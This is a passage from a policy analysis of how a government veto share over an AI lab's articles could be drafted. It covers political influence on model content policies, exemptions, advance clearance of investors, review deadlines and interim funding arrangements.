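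R Street fears that a government with influence over an AI company would use it to shape what the company's models tell people. None of the five layers covers a model's answers or a lab's content policies. But a minister deciding on a $20 billion funding round could hint that changing a content policy would help win approval. A vaguer veto would give the minister more of these opportunities, because a lab that is unsure whether it needs consent will usually ask. The rules on capability transfer and avoidance are the vaguest of the five, so R Street's objection applies most to them.

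The articles could reduce this risk by letting the special shareholder refuse consent only because of who would gain control of the lab or its capabilities, and by requiring written reasons. A refusal over jobs, prices or the model's answers to political questions would then be invalid. But written reasons would also give every disappointed buyer something to challenge in court, and a minister could still give a security reason for a political decision. Courts tend to defer to governments on national security, especially when the evidence is secret.

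### Exceptions, and what they let back in

Vetoes usually exempt transactions "in the ordinary course" so that they don't cover routine business. That phrase would be risky in a lab's articles, because what is ordinary depends on what the company does. A lab that licensed its weights to a new cloud company every month could soon argue that such licences were ordinary. Listing the exceptions would be safer: use of the model through an interface, help with using it, employees' access to their own work, and hosting by approved companies under approved security terms. Even with this list, the veto would not cover distillation, since a company copying the model's answers uses the same interface as everybody else.

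Advance clearance would help with investors and hosts that the government already trusts. For instance, the special shareholder could clear a pension fund for a year to buy up to 5 percent of the lab, with no observer and no technical information. The fund could then join a funding round the same day. The hospital group could get a similar clearance for a standard licence. But officials would be approving a company before seeing the deal, and the company's owner might later change. Clearance should end automatically if the cleared company changes owner, although the lab might not learn of the change for some time.

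A company could exploit a review deadline by choosing when to apply. It might send a complicated contract just before an election, or 20 applications in one week. The review period should start only when the special shareholder has the full contract, but an official could then delay a deal indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents. A compromise would give the special shareholder five business days to request anything missing and allow one 30-day extension. A difficult deal could still take more than two months.

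That might be too long for a lab that was running out of money. The articles could let an investor pay at once and receive shares up to the 15 percent limit, but withhold the observer's seat, the technical briefings and any copy of the weights until the minister consented. If the minister refused, the investor would keep an ordinary shareholding. But a lab that had already spent the money and expected to need more would have a strong reason to press the minister to agree.
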